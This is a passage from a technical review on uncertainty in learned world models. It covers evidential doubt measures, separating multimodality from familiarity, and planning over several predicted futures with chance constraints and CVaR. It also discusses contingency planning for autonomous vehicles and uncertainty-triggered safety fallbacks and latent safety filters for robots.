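Wen and colleagues tried to estimate familiarity without an ensemble. Their Lucid World Model replaces the fixed 1% uniform share in DreamerV3's predictions with a share that depends on the evidence for the transition. The network's raw outputs become non-negative evidence counts e₁ to e_K, one for each class, with a total of S. The model then computes

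u = W / (W + S)

p_c = (1 − u) e_c / S + u / K

W is a constant, usually 2, and u is the "doubt", which cannot go below 0.01. With eight examples' worth of evidence, u is 0.2. With no evidence, u is 1 and the prediction is uniform. By the same formula, DreamerV3's fixed 1% corresponds to 198 examples' worth of evidence for every transition.

A network does not literally count examples, and ordinary training on outcomes cannot set the total S because predictions with the same probabilities can have very different totals. Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero, so that it should remain only where recorded transitions support it.

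One method carries doubt along a rollout by converting each step's average doubt ū into trust, τ = (1 − ū)/0.99, and multiplying the trust values across steps. A step with a doubt of 0.40 has a trust of 0.61. Two such steps reduce the trust in everything after them to 0.37, even if the later steps look familiar. This should help when a rollout starts in an unfamiliar state and drifts to a familiar one. It would help less with the rollouts in *Biased Dreams* that start in familiar states if no single step looked unfamiliar.

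The tests covered four base models (DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM) and seventeen rival measures, eleven in each of two tests. In one test, Wen and colleagues opened a room in a maze that had been closed during training. They calculated how often a frame from the new room scored higher than a familiar frame, where 0.5 is chance:

| Base model | Doubt | Prediction entropy | Disagreement of five prediction networks |
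| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A score below 0.5 means that, by this measure, the new room looked more familiar than the old maze. The room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the models made sharp, low-entropy predictions there. In the other test, random actions replaced the real ones in imagined rollouts, and doubt rose more than any rival measure in all 16 combinations of model and task.

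Doubt also signalled all 20 consecutive falls of a simulated cheetah, a median of four steps ahead, while prediction entropy signalled none. All the falls come from one task and one base model. Wen and colleagues also report no false alarm rate, which matters because a constant alarm would precede every fall too.

In a separate maze test, the agent turned round when its uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. It reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 when it ignored uncertainty. The test was a single pair of runs in one maze, with a dead end that the researchers had repainted after training. Stronger evidence comes from the survival game Crafter, where choosing among imagined futures by trust reduced deaths by only 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 seeds.

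Low trust may only mean that a rollout is long. Late in one training run, doubt averaged 0.096, which reduces trust to about a quarter after 15 steps. To remove the effect of length, Wen and colleagues compared imagined steps at the same depth. Dropping the least trusted fifth reduced prediction error by 11.0%, compared with 3.6% when they used entropy to choose which steps to drop.

Doubt can also be high because there are real alternatives, rather than because the model is ignorant. In Wen and colleagues' idealised analysis, training settles on a doubt of at least K times the probability of the least likely class, where K is the number of classes. If a variable has two equally likely classes, "steps out" and "waits", its doubt remains 1 however many pedestrians the training data include. With 32 classes of which only two are likely, the minimum is close to zero. Similarly, in training runs,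 doubt fell as the model improved but stayed highest at a distant step where chaotic movement made accurate prediction impossible.

### Reading multimodality and familiarity together

A monitor should therefore measure multimodality and familiarity separately. With an ensemble, it can compute JSD within each member and average the results, then measure disagreement between the members. Computing JSD on the pooled prediction would mix multimodality with disagreement. If half the members predicted only one outcome and half predicted only another, the pooled score would be 0.69, the same as if every member had predicted both outcomes as equally likely.

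| | One predicted outcome | Several predicted outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | The outcome is probably right, as on an empty road in ordinary weather | The alternatives are probably real, as with a pedestrian at the kerb |
| Unfamiliar | The prediction is a confident guess, as when a model trained on dry roads predicts braking on ice | The alternatives may be guesses, and the real outcome may not be among them |

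Familiarity should be assessed first, because it determines what the multimodality measure means. An unfamiliar situation with one predicted outcome is the most misleading combination, because a monitor that measured only multimodality would treat it like the empty road. If the model predicted several outcomes in an unfamiliar situation, the same monitor would raise an alarm, but a planner should not rely on the predicted probabilities. More data of the right kind could show which outcomes are real. At the familiar kerb, more examples of the same scene would only make the probabilities more precise. Narrowing down the outcomes would require a new observation, such as where the pedestrian is looking.

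A familiar situation with one predicted outcome can still be dangerous. The members may all make the same mistake, like the Gaussians that all predict 0, and only a comparison with real outcomes would reveal it. They may also miss a rare branch. If half of the members give a collision a probability of 2% and the other half give it none, their disagreement is only 0.007 nats, which is too small for most monitors to detect.

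Squared-error disagreement and doubt can both be high when a familiar situation has several possible outcomes. If the designer sets the familiarity threshold using only scenes with one outcome, the monitor may therefore classify the pedestrian at the kerb as unfamiliar. The calibration scenes should include common situations with several known outcomes. During a rollout, the monitor should keep the lowest familiarity reached so far, or a running product such as trust, because the final step may look familiar even after the prediction has gone wrong.

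## Planning with several futures instead of their average

A planner compares candidate actions using the outcomes the world model predicts for each. If it averages each action's predicted outcomes first, it may choose a different action than if it considered the outcomes separately, and that choice can cause a collision.

### An obstacle between the branches

Suppose an obstacle covers the line from −0.3 to 0.3, and the agent's action u shifts both possible landing points by u. The object then lands near −1 + u or 1 + u, each with probability one half and the usual standard deviation of 0.1.

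At u = 0, both branches miss the obstacle by seven standard deviations, but their mean is 0, the middle of the obstacle. At u = 1, the branches are at 0 and 2. Their mean of 1 is well clear, but the object hits the obstacle almost every time it takes the left branch.

| Shift u | Does the mean hit the obstacle? | True collision risk | Risk under a single Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | About 0 | 0.23 |
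| 0.7 | No | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | No | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2.6 | No | About 0 | 0.009 |

The single Gaussian has the correct mean and variance for every action but still ranks u = 1 as safer than u = 0. Its estimate doesn't fall below 1% until the shift reaches about 2.6, although the object was safe without any shift.

A safety margin around the mean can increase risk. A planner that only keeps the mean outside the obstacle could choose a shift of just over 0.3, which happens to be safe. Adding a margin of 0.4 increases the shift to 0.7 and the risk to 25%. A margin of 0.7 raises the risk to 50%.

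### The cost of the mean and the mean of the cost

Let C(y, u) be the cost when action u leads to outcome y. A mean-only planner and a distributional planner score the action differently:

mean-only: C(E[Y | u], u)

distributional: E[C(Y, u) | u]

The two scores are equal if the cost is a linear function of the outcome. They can also rank actions the same way when it isn't. If the cost is the squared distance to a target, the distributional score is the mean's score plus the variance, so the ranking is the same when actions only shift the distribution. With a collision cost, the scores can rank actions differently because the cost jumps at the edge of the obstacle, and the mean can be outside the obstacle while half of the probability is inside it.

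With a mixture, the planner can add up the probability of a failure F branch by branch, as Huang does:

Pr(F | u) = Σₖ πₖ(u) Pr(F | u, k)

For u = 1, this gives 0.5 × 0.997 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.499. The weights depend on u because an action can also change how likely each branch is.

A planner can save computing time by checking only the centre of each branch, but this ignores the scatter around the centre. At u = 0.65, the left branch is centred at −0.35, just outside the obstacle, so this method gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 15%.

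### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A planner that minimises expected cost may accept a small chance of a crash to save a little time. A designer who doesn't want that trade can impose a chance constraint, Pr(F | u) ≤ δ, and have the planner pick the lowest-cost action that satisfies it. Another option is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1 − α of outcomes, so a level of 0.9 covers the worst 10%.

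Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 5% chance of stepping out. Driving on carries a penalty of 1 if the pedestrian waits and 20 if there is a collision. Slowing down carries a penalty of 3 in either case.

| Criterion | Drive on | Slow down | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the most likely outcome | 1 | 3 | Drive on |
| Expected cost | 1.95 | 3 | Drive on |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 10.5 | 3 | Slow down |
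| Chance constraint with δ = 1% | 5% risk | No risk | Slow down |

The worst 10% of outcomes for driving on are the 5% with a collision and another 5% without one, so their average cost is (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5. The rare collision therefore determines the choice under CVaR, whereas a planner minimizing expected cost would slow down only if the cost of a collision were above 41.

CVaR can still dilute a branch that is much rarer than the tail it covers. If the pedestrian steps out with probability 1%, the CVaR of driving on is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the car drives on. A chance constraint doesn't dilute the branch, but it treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike. If the world model omits the branch, the car drives on under every criterion in the table.

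### A robot, a disc and two possible paths

Huang's second experiment, the robot near an obstacle, has the same structure as the example on the line. The robot starts at a height Y₀ close to 0 and heads for a goal one unit to the right. A disc of radius 0.18 blocks the middle of the direct route. The robot chooses a number u between −0.55 and 0.55, and its height at step j of 12 is then

y = Y₀ + (u ± 0.24) sin(πj/12)

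plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.018. Chance decides between plus and minus, and the probability of the upper path ranges from about one third to two thirds, depending mainly on u. At u = 0, a robot that starts at height 0 passes above or below the disc with 0.06 to spare, a little over three standard deviations of the noise.

Each model trained on 8,000 recorded paths. Averaged over five seeds, their predictions compared with the simulator as follows:

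| Model | Energy distance | Average error in failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single predicted path | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Single Gaussian of matching size | 0.188 | 0.350 |
| Weighted list of paths | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| Mixture | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Mixture with consistency term | 0.012 | 0.050 |

The consistency term is the one that encourages direct and step-by-step predictions to agree.

For each of 160 new starting positions, the planners compared 41 values of u. The cost was the length of the path, plus 8 for a collision. Huang then ran each chosen action 768 times in the simulator. All the mixture rows below use the version with the consistency term:

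| Model and planning criterion | Collisions | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture, cost of the mean path | 55.6% | 1.197 |
| Mixture, expected cost | 0.25% | 1.163 |
| Mixture, chance constraint of 5% | 0.95% | 1.163 |
| Mixture, CVaR over the worst 10% | 0.16% | 1.167 |
| Single Gaussian, expected cost | 0.00% | 1.454 |
| Weighted list, expected cost | 6.0% | 1.162 |
| Single predicted path | 55.9% | 1.196 |
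| Simulator itself, expected cost | 0.18% | 1.162 |

The first two rows use the same trained network, so only the planning differs. The simulator's formulas explain the 55.6%. At u = 0, the mean path runs into the disc, so the mean-only planner rejects that action even though it is safe. For a robot starting at height 0, the mean path first clears the disc at a u of about 0.22. That value of u also moves the lower path to a height of −0.02, almost through the disc's centre, and the robot takes the lower path about 58% of the time.

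Huang varied the collision penalty from 2 to 16, but the mean-only planner still collided in about 56% of cases. The mean path it scored already avoided the disc, so the penalty never applied. Planning on the mean also gained nothing from the mixture, since the model that could predict only one path did just as well.

The single Gaussian erred in the other direction by putting probability between the two paths, where the disc is, so every short route looked dangerous. The planner avoided collisions, but its path was about 25% longer than the mixture's. The formulas give roughly that length for the largest allowed shift, 0.55, so the planner apparently moved as far as it could. Ignoring the modes can therefore reduce either safety or efficiency, depending on how the planner simplifies the prediction.

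The detour planned with the Gaussian would be worth its length if the collision penalty were above about 120, compared with the 8 that Huang used. With a penalty that high, a planner using the mixture could also choose a detour, because at a shift of 0.5 both paths pass above the disc.

The weighted list included both paths but not the noise around them, and the planner collided in 6% of cases by passing too close to the disc. The chance constraint produced more collisions than expected cost did, probably because it allows any risk below 5%.

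Errors in the branch probabilities mattered little here. The consistency term raised the average error in these probabilities from 0.016 to 0.054, but planning on expected cost led to collisions in 0.25% of cases with or without the term. When one action is safe on both branches, the planner can choose it without precise branch probabilities.

Huang designed this environment to branch and put the obstacle where averaging does the most harm. As in his first experiment, the mixture had as many components as there were branches, and neither branch was rare. The experiment clearly shows how averaging can mislead a planner, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary environments.

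### Contingency planning

Huang's robot chose u once and couldn't react when it saw which way its path was bending. A car can usually wait a moment to see what a pedestrian does, so a contingency planner chooses one shared opening move and prepares a separate continuation for each predicted outcome. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites a 2013 planner by Hardy and Campbell that worked this way.

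Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, minimise

J_shared(plan up to t_b) + Σ_λ p(λ) J_λ(plan after t_b)

The branching time t_b is when the planner expects to know what the other driver is doing, and λ runs over the driver's possible intentions. At every time step, the planner repeats the following procedure:

1. Generate many opening moves that last until t_b, and discard any that are too risky given all the predicted intentions.
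2. For each remaining opening and each intention, generate continuations and keep the cheapest one that is safe against that intention.
3. Add the cost of the opening to the probability-weighted costs of its continuations, and choose the opening with the lowest total.
4. Carry out only the first step, observe the other driver, and update the probabilities.

Suppose braking for the pedestrian at the kerb carries a penalty of 10, while easing off for a second carries a penalty of 1 and leaves enough room to brake later. There is a 95% probability that the pedestrian waits, in which case driving on adds no further penalty. A contingency plan that eases off and then brakes only if the pedestrian steps out therefore has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. A single fixed plan that is safe in both cases has to include the braking, so its penalty is at least 10.

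The update in the last step follows Bayes' rule. It multiplies each intention's probability by how likely the observed movement was under that intention, then rescales the results to add up to one. If there were two equally likely intentions and the movement was three times as likely under the first as under the second, the first intention's probability rises to 75%.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the method at a simulated T-junction with two other vehicles, each with two possible intentions. Over 100 runs, the contingency planner averaged 7.0 metres per second without a collision. A planner that sought one path safe against every intention averaged 6.1, also without a collision. A planner that considered only the most likely intention averaged 7.4 but had a collision rate of 3.9%. That rate may count time steps, since 3.9% of 100 runs is not a whole number. The contingency planner's extra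 speed came with smaller gaps and harder braking, because it delayed the decision to brake.

In a second test, the car had to overtake by moving into another vehicle's lane, starting from 30 different arrangements. The contingency planner took 3.8 seconds on average, while the planner that used a single path for all intentions never overtook.

The branching time affects both safety and speed. At the T-junction, the planner found no plan that met its risk limit when the branching time was 2.0 seconds or less, because its plans relied on information that would arrive too late. When branching happens very late, the possible futures share nearly the whole plan, and the advantage over a single plan disappears. The exact value mattered less, because the planner updates its beliefs and replans at every step. A fixed time of 2.4 seconds gave almost the same speed as a planner given the actual time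 when the intention became clear.

Waiting for certainty can also rule out an option. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossing where the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of the other vehicles' behaviour, but could keep both of its planned routes open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the more ambitious route with a cautious one that stayed available for longer.

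The planner also groups the predictions to keep the number of continuations small. For each prediction, it computes a corridor of positions that the car can reach without a collision. If two corridors overlap enough, it keeps only their intersection, and a path inside it is safe under both predictions. Unlike deleting the less likely predictions, grouping keeps rare dangers in the plan. But the planner also limits the number of branches, and if too many groups remain, it drops the least probable ones.

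In 100 simulated merges into traffic with three other vehicles, the results were:

| Planner | Successful | Aborted | Collisions | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely prediction only | 87 | 7 | 6 | 36 ms |
| One plan for the four most likely predictions | 87 | 13 | 0 | 64 ms |
| A branch for each of the four | 92 | 7 | 1 | 233 ms |
| Two branches after merging | 96 | 4 | 0 | 64 ms |
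| Three branches after merging | 96 | 4 | 0 | 99 ms |

The first two planners succeeded equally often but failed in different ways. One ignored dangerous alternatives and collided, while the other tried to satisfy every alternative at once and abandoned more merges. The same two problems appeared in Huang's experiment. The difference between 92 and 96 successes may be chance, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

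Contingency planners can also rely too heavily on assumptions about other drivers. They may predict that another driver will continue as before or, as in the reactive version in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), respond to the car. Mustafa and colleagues saw a rival planner brake in the middle of a lane change because it assumed the vehicle behind would yield. If that driver reacts late, a continuation that looked safe can lead to a crash.

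### When one plan is enough

A single plan works well if one path avoids all the alternatives, as u = 0 did on the line. Manas and Paschke (2026) argue for this simpler approach in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*. Their planner looks for one path that keeps a minimum distance from every predicted position of every vehicle, whatever its probability, and it replans every tenth of a second.

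They ran 300 simulated episodes per method on motorways and at junctions. Their planner succeeded in 99.3% of its episodes without a collision. Two branching planners succeeded in 45% and 49%. A planner that considered only the most likely prediction succeeded in 39% and collided in 15.3%.

These figures are weaker evidence about branching than they appear. Most of the branching planners' failures were time-outs, and a single time-out ended the episode. At the junction designed to test multimodal predictions, one branching planner never finished, but the other succeeded in 94% of episodes, compared with 100% for the single-path planner. It took 410 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 111 for the single-path planner. The planner that used only the most likely prediction also lacked the strict distance rule, so some of its collisions may not have been caused by the missing modes.

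In Bouzidi and colleagues' merging scenarios, by contrast, a planner using a single plan for all the predictions was the most likely to abandon the merge. A gap in traffic may be usable if the driver behind yields and unusable otherwise, so no single path works well in both cases. Contingency planning is most useful in situations like this, provided the car detects in time which case it is in.

### The cost of branching over long horizons

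Branches multiply along a rollout, so three outcomes per step give 59,049 sequences after ten steps. The number also multiplies with each additional road user. In Bouzidi and colleagues' crossing example, 12 other road users with six predictions each make about 2.2 billion combinations. But a single path that avoids every prediction has to satisfy only 72 distance conditions per time step, one for each prediction.

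Bouzidi and colleagues limit this growth by branching only once. This assumes that the car learns everything it needs at the same moment, although a nearby pedestrian may reveal an intention well before a distant one. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) allows a separate branching time for each person. The continuations share a plan until the first person's intention is clear, then split into groups, and split again when the next person's intention is clear.

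In 100 simulations of a robot meeting two people one after the other, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the second encounter closely followed the first. In some, the robot stopped and couldn't continue. In others, the solver had not converged, and the robot came too close to a person.

The average computing time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step, which is still too slow for real time because each step represents 0.2 seconds of movement. With four other vehicles and 16 combinations of intentions, the median was 2.14 seconds.

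These planners got their predictions from motion forecasters or hand-written driver models, and none of the tests used a world model trained for reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest using Branch-JEPA's list of weighted futures for contingency planning, but have not tested this.

*ELVIS* (2026) plans inside a Dreamer-type latent world model, where long rollouts raise two further problems. The first comes from a common planning method that samples many action sequences and moves towards the average of the best ones. If half of the best sequences swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, their average goes straight into it, even if the world model predicted both routes perfectly. *ELVIS* therefore keeps a separate Gaussian for each group of action sequences.

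The other problem is that prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout. Where the model is uncertain, *ELVIS* relies less on the distant part of the rollout and more on a learned estimate of future reward. This keeps the planner from acting on unreliable predictions, but a collision in that part affects the decision only to the extent that the reward estimate already accounts for it.

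## Using uncertainty to trigger a safe fallback

Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed an alarm that would hand control to a safe policy or a human. It needs only a measure of multimodality, whereas a planner that weighs every predicted future has to score how bad each one would be. They did not build the alarm, so the details have to come mostly from research on safety filters, which check a robot's actions one by one and replace those that look unsafe.

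### Setting up the alarm

At every time step, the monitor would go through four steps:

1. Compute the measure, such as JSD, on the world model's prediction for the intended action.
2. Compare it with a threshold that the designer has set on data not used for training.
3. If the measure is above the threshold, replace the action with the fallback.
4. Return control to the agent once a condition for resuming holds.

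If the car brakes, the pedestrian at the kerb may still either step out or wait, so the prediction for braking also has two modes. The measured uncertainty can therefore be as high for this fallback as for driving on.

For the second step, the designer can pick a threshold that only 5% of harmless examples exceed, which limits false alarms. With examples of actions that led to a failure, the designer can instead limit misses by using conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. Suppose there are n failure examples, a higher score means more danger, and the acceptable miss rate is δ. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position δ(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. A new dangerous action from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it scores below the threshold with probability at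 most δ.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) used this method for a simulated ball that rolls through a maze with a block in it. With 598 dangerous examples and a miss rate of 2%, the threshold was the 11th lowest score. The method needs at least 49 dangerous examples for a miss rate of 2% and 999 for 0.1%, and someone has to record or simulate those failures.

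### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose 1% of states are critical, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 states, 100 are critical and 95 of these raise an alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The share depends heavily on how common danger is:

| Critical states | Real alarms per 10,000 states | False alarms per 10,000 states | Share of alarms that are real |
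| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

If 1% of states are critical, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on the fallback. If every fallback is equally disruptive and always prevents the harm, it is worth using when the harm is more than about six times as bad as the disruption from one fallback. Easing off the accelerator clearly meets this condition. Calling a human may not, because a monitor that checks ten times a second with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Many would come in runs, since consecutive states are similar, but a supervisor would still soon stop taking them seriously.

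In the ball maze, 16.8% of the recorded actions were dangerous, because the data came from random pushes. When set to miss about 2% of dangerous actions, the three filters that Mootz and colleagues compared refused between 16% and 32% of the safe ones. These rates imply that about 55% of the actions the best filter refused were dangerous. If only 1% of all actions had been dangerous, the same error rates would have reduced that share to about 6%.

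### Handover, stopping and resuming

An alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Because the robot's actions take effect with a delay, it may have too little time to stop.

Handing control to a human takes longer than braking automatically. If a supervisor takes five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time and needs another 14 metres to stop under hard braking. The alarm would have to sound 83 metres before the pedestrian, compared with 14 metres for automatic braking. A handover is therefore a sensible response to sudden danger only if an automatic fallback can keep the car safe until the human is ready.

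Mootz and colleagues consider a fallback policy safe if, from the state that follows the intended action, it can reach, without a failure on the way, a set of states where it can remain safely for good. Braking meets this condition in their maze because only the ball moves. In all 2,500 test runs they checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. Stopping a car in a motorway lane doesn't meet the condition, because another car may hit it from behind. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that can effectively "stop time" in any state.

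Staying still can be dangerous, so a safe fallback sometimes has to move the robot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, and the safe response was to lift the pan. A filter whose world model had learned only from colour images lifted it in 3 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted it. A third filter received only colour images during the test, but its world model had learned to predict infrared images in training. It also lifted the pan every time, though earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. Its world model had apparently learned that lifting helps without being able to infer the wax's temperature.

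Resuming is difficult with a multimodality measure because the measure stays high for as long as the pedestrian stands at the kerb, so a car that waits for it to fall may never move. Similarly, in the ball maze, time ran out before the ball reached the goal or an obstacle in 61% and 68% of the episodes where the goal was reachable with the two most cautious filters, compared with 22% for the best filter.

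A fallback that changes the situation makes it easier to resume. In a simulation in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), the safety policy pulled a robot arm back from a vase, the predicted safety rose, and the original policy took over again. Some episodes still went unfinished because the original policy had not learned to continue from such positions. A designer could also set a lower threshold for resuming than for the alarm, so that control doesn't switch back and forth. They could add a time limit after which the car creeps forward or asks for help.

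### Uncertainty is not danger

The main objection to the proposal is that the number of modes does not measure danger. The fallback triggers when a car could take either of two empty lanes, but not when the model predicts a single, certain crash.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested a related signal in simulation. A robot crosses an arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. At every step, a planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions and picks the one with the lowest cost:

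cost = final distance to the goal + λ × risk

There is also a small penalty for effort. Wang kept the planner and the world model the same and changed only the risk term and its weight λ. Each condition had 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision:

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
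| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest lidar distance along the path | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement raised the number of collisions. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that a moving obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has seen it, so the ensemble members agree about it. They disagree more in open areas with little training data, so the penalty steers the robot away from those areas and sometimes towards obstacles.

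The rise from 26% to 34% is not conclusive by itself. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, the difference would be about 1.75 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. Matching the episodes may strengthen the evidence. The difference between disagreement (34%) and the collision predictor (14%) is much clearer.

The comparison also favours the other signals. Without a risk term, the planner's cost does not account for obstacles, so the lidar penalty adds important information that the cost otherwise lacks. A penalty on disagreement might do less harm, or even help, in a planner that already avoids predicted collisions.

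Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and costs jump, as they do in a collision. Where the agent sees everything and the dynamics are smooth, uncertainty penalties "behave more sensibly". Wang did not test camera images, and the two lidar-based signals would need redesigning for other environments.

Wang tested ensemble disagreement rather than multimodality. The two could differ most near moving obstacles. If an obstacle might turn left or right, the members of a good ensemble would all predict the same two modes, so disagreement would be low and JSD high. A multimodality penalty might therefore have done better in this arena, although it would not account for whether either turn leads to a collision.

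Wang recommends checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. One suitable measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Wang suggests rejecting signals with an AUC below 0.65. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.60, and the collision predictor had 0.97. The CoinRun results cannot be used to calculate this AUC for the four multimodality measures, because the masked transitions there were not chosen for being dangerous.

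### Weighing each branch by its consequence

The obvious reply to the objection is to keep the branches and add a cost to each. Let cₖ be the expected cost if branch k occurs, and let c̄ = Σₖ πₖ cₖ be the average over the branches. Two simple measures are

spread of cost = √( Σₖ πₖ (cₖ − c̄)² )

worst cost = the largest cₖ among branches with πₖ ≥ p_min

The floor p_min keeps components that the network hardly uses from setting off the alarm.

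For the object that lands near −1 or +1, suppose there is again a barrier between 0.8 and 1.2, with a cost of 1 for hitting it and 0 otherwise. The branch at +1 hits the barrier 95% of the time, so its cost is 0.95, and the branch at −1 costs nothing. With a floor of 1%, the measures are:

| Prediction | JSD | Expected cost | Spread of cost | Worst cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split, no barrier | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
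| Even split, barrier at +1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5% chance of the branch at +1, with barrier | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% chance of the branch at +1, with barrier | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Only the branch at +1, with barrier | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

Neither cost measure responds to the harmless split, which JSD cannot distinguish from the dangerous one. But the spread of cost is zero for the certain crash, because its cost is certain, so the spread needs to be used together with the expected cost.

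The worst cost handles the certain crash but misses the 0.5% branch, which is below the floor. It can also miss a collision with a total probability of 1.5% if the network represents it as three components of 0.5% each, because all three are below the floor. The monitor should therefore merge components with the same decoded outcome before it applies the floor. Conditional value at risk would avoid the sharp cut-off, but it would dilute very rare branches.

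The monitor should compute the same measure for the fallback and switch only if the fallback scores better. On a motorway, the worst outcome of stopping may be more severe than that of driving on.

The closest published equivalent is SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues developed for robots that keep learning while they work. Its fallback is an older, cautious policy. Before each action, the robot adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to the predicted future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over. The prediction includes a penalty for ensemble disagreement, so a lack of knowledge about an action's outcome raises its predicted cost. The sum stays low when the possible outcomes are two harmless, familiar ones, but rises when a crash is certain.

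Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This limits the average cost, so a rare crash counts only in proportion to its probability. The proof requires a cautious policy that is already safe, a model whose error bounds hold, and Gaussian noise with the same variance in every state. A pedestrian whose possible futures split in two only at the kerb violates the last assumption. The method was tested with five random seeds on a small remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres. It roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the safety budget throughout training.

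### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter also judges actions by their consequences. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the design for robots that work from camera images. A classifier gives each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. Inside the world model, the system then learns a value

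V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the next latent state. V(z) is the lowest margin that the robot would reach from z if it always took the safest action. A negative value means that a failure is unavoidable. The filter allows an action if the value of the predicted next state is above a small threshold, and otherwise it carries out the safest action.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that this equation does not account for aleatoric uncertainty and so optimises the expected violation. Averaging can hide a rare outcome. For example, if an action leads to a value of +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, the average is 0.90 and the filter allows it.

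Their own extension, UNISafe, addresses epistemic uncertainty. It treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, so the robot learns to avoid situations unlike the model's training data as well as failures that the model can predict. They measure disagreement with a variant of JSD that has an exact formula for Gaussian ensemble members. To set the threshold, they use recorded runs that should resemble the training data. For each run, they find the disagreement level that only a small fraction of its steps exceed, then set the threshold high enough to exceed that level in most runs. This guarantees that a new run of the same kind will probably have few false alarms, but it does not limit how many failures the filter misses.

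In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty alarm | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With the largest noise that any member predicts | 64% | 25% | 11% |

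The last row is the closest to an alarm based on aleatoric uncertainty, and it did worse than disagreement on all three outcomes. Each ensemble member predicts a single Gaussian, so this comparison doesn't test multimodality. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption may fail when the dynamics are multimodal. They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with their filter than with a version that lacked the uncertainty alarm.

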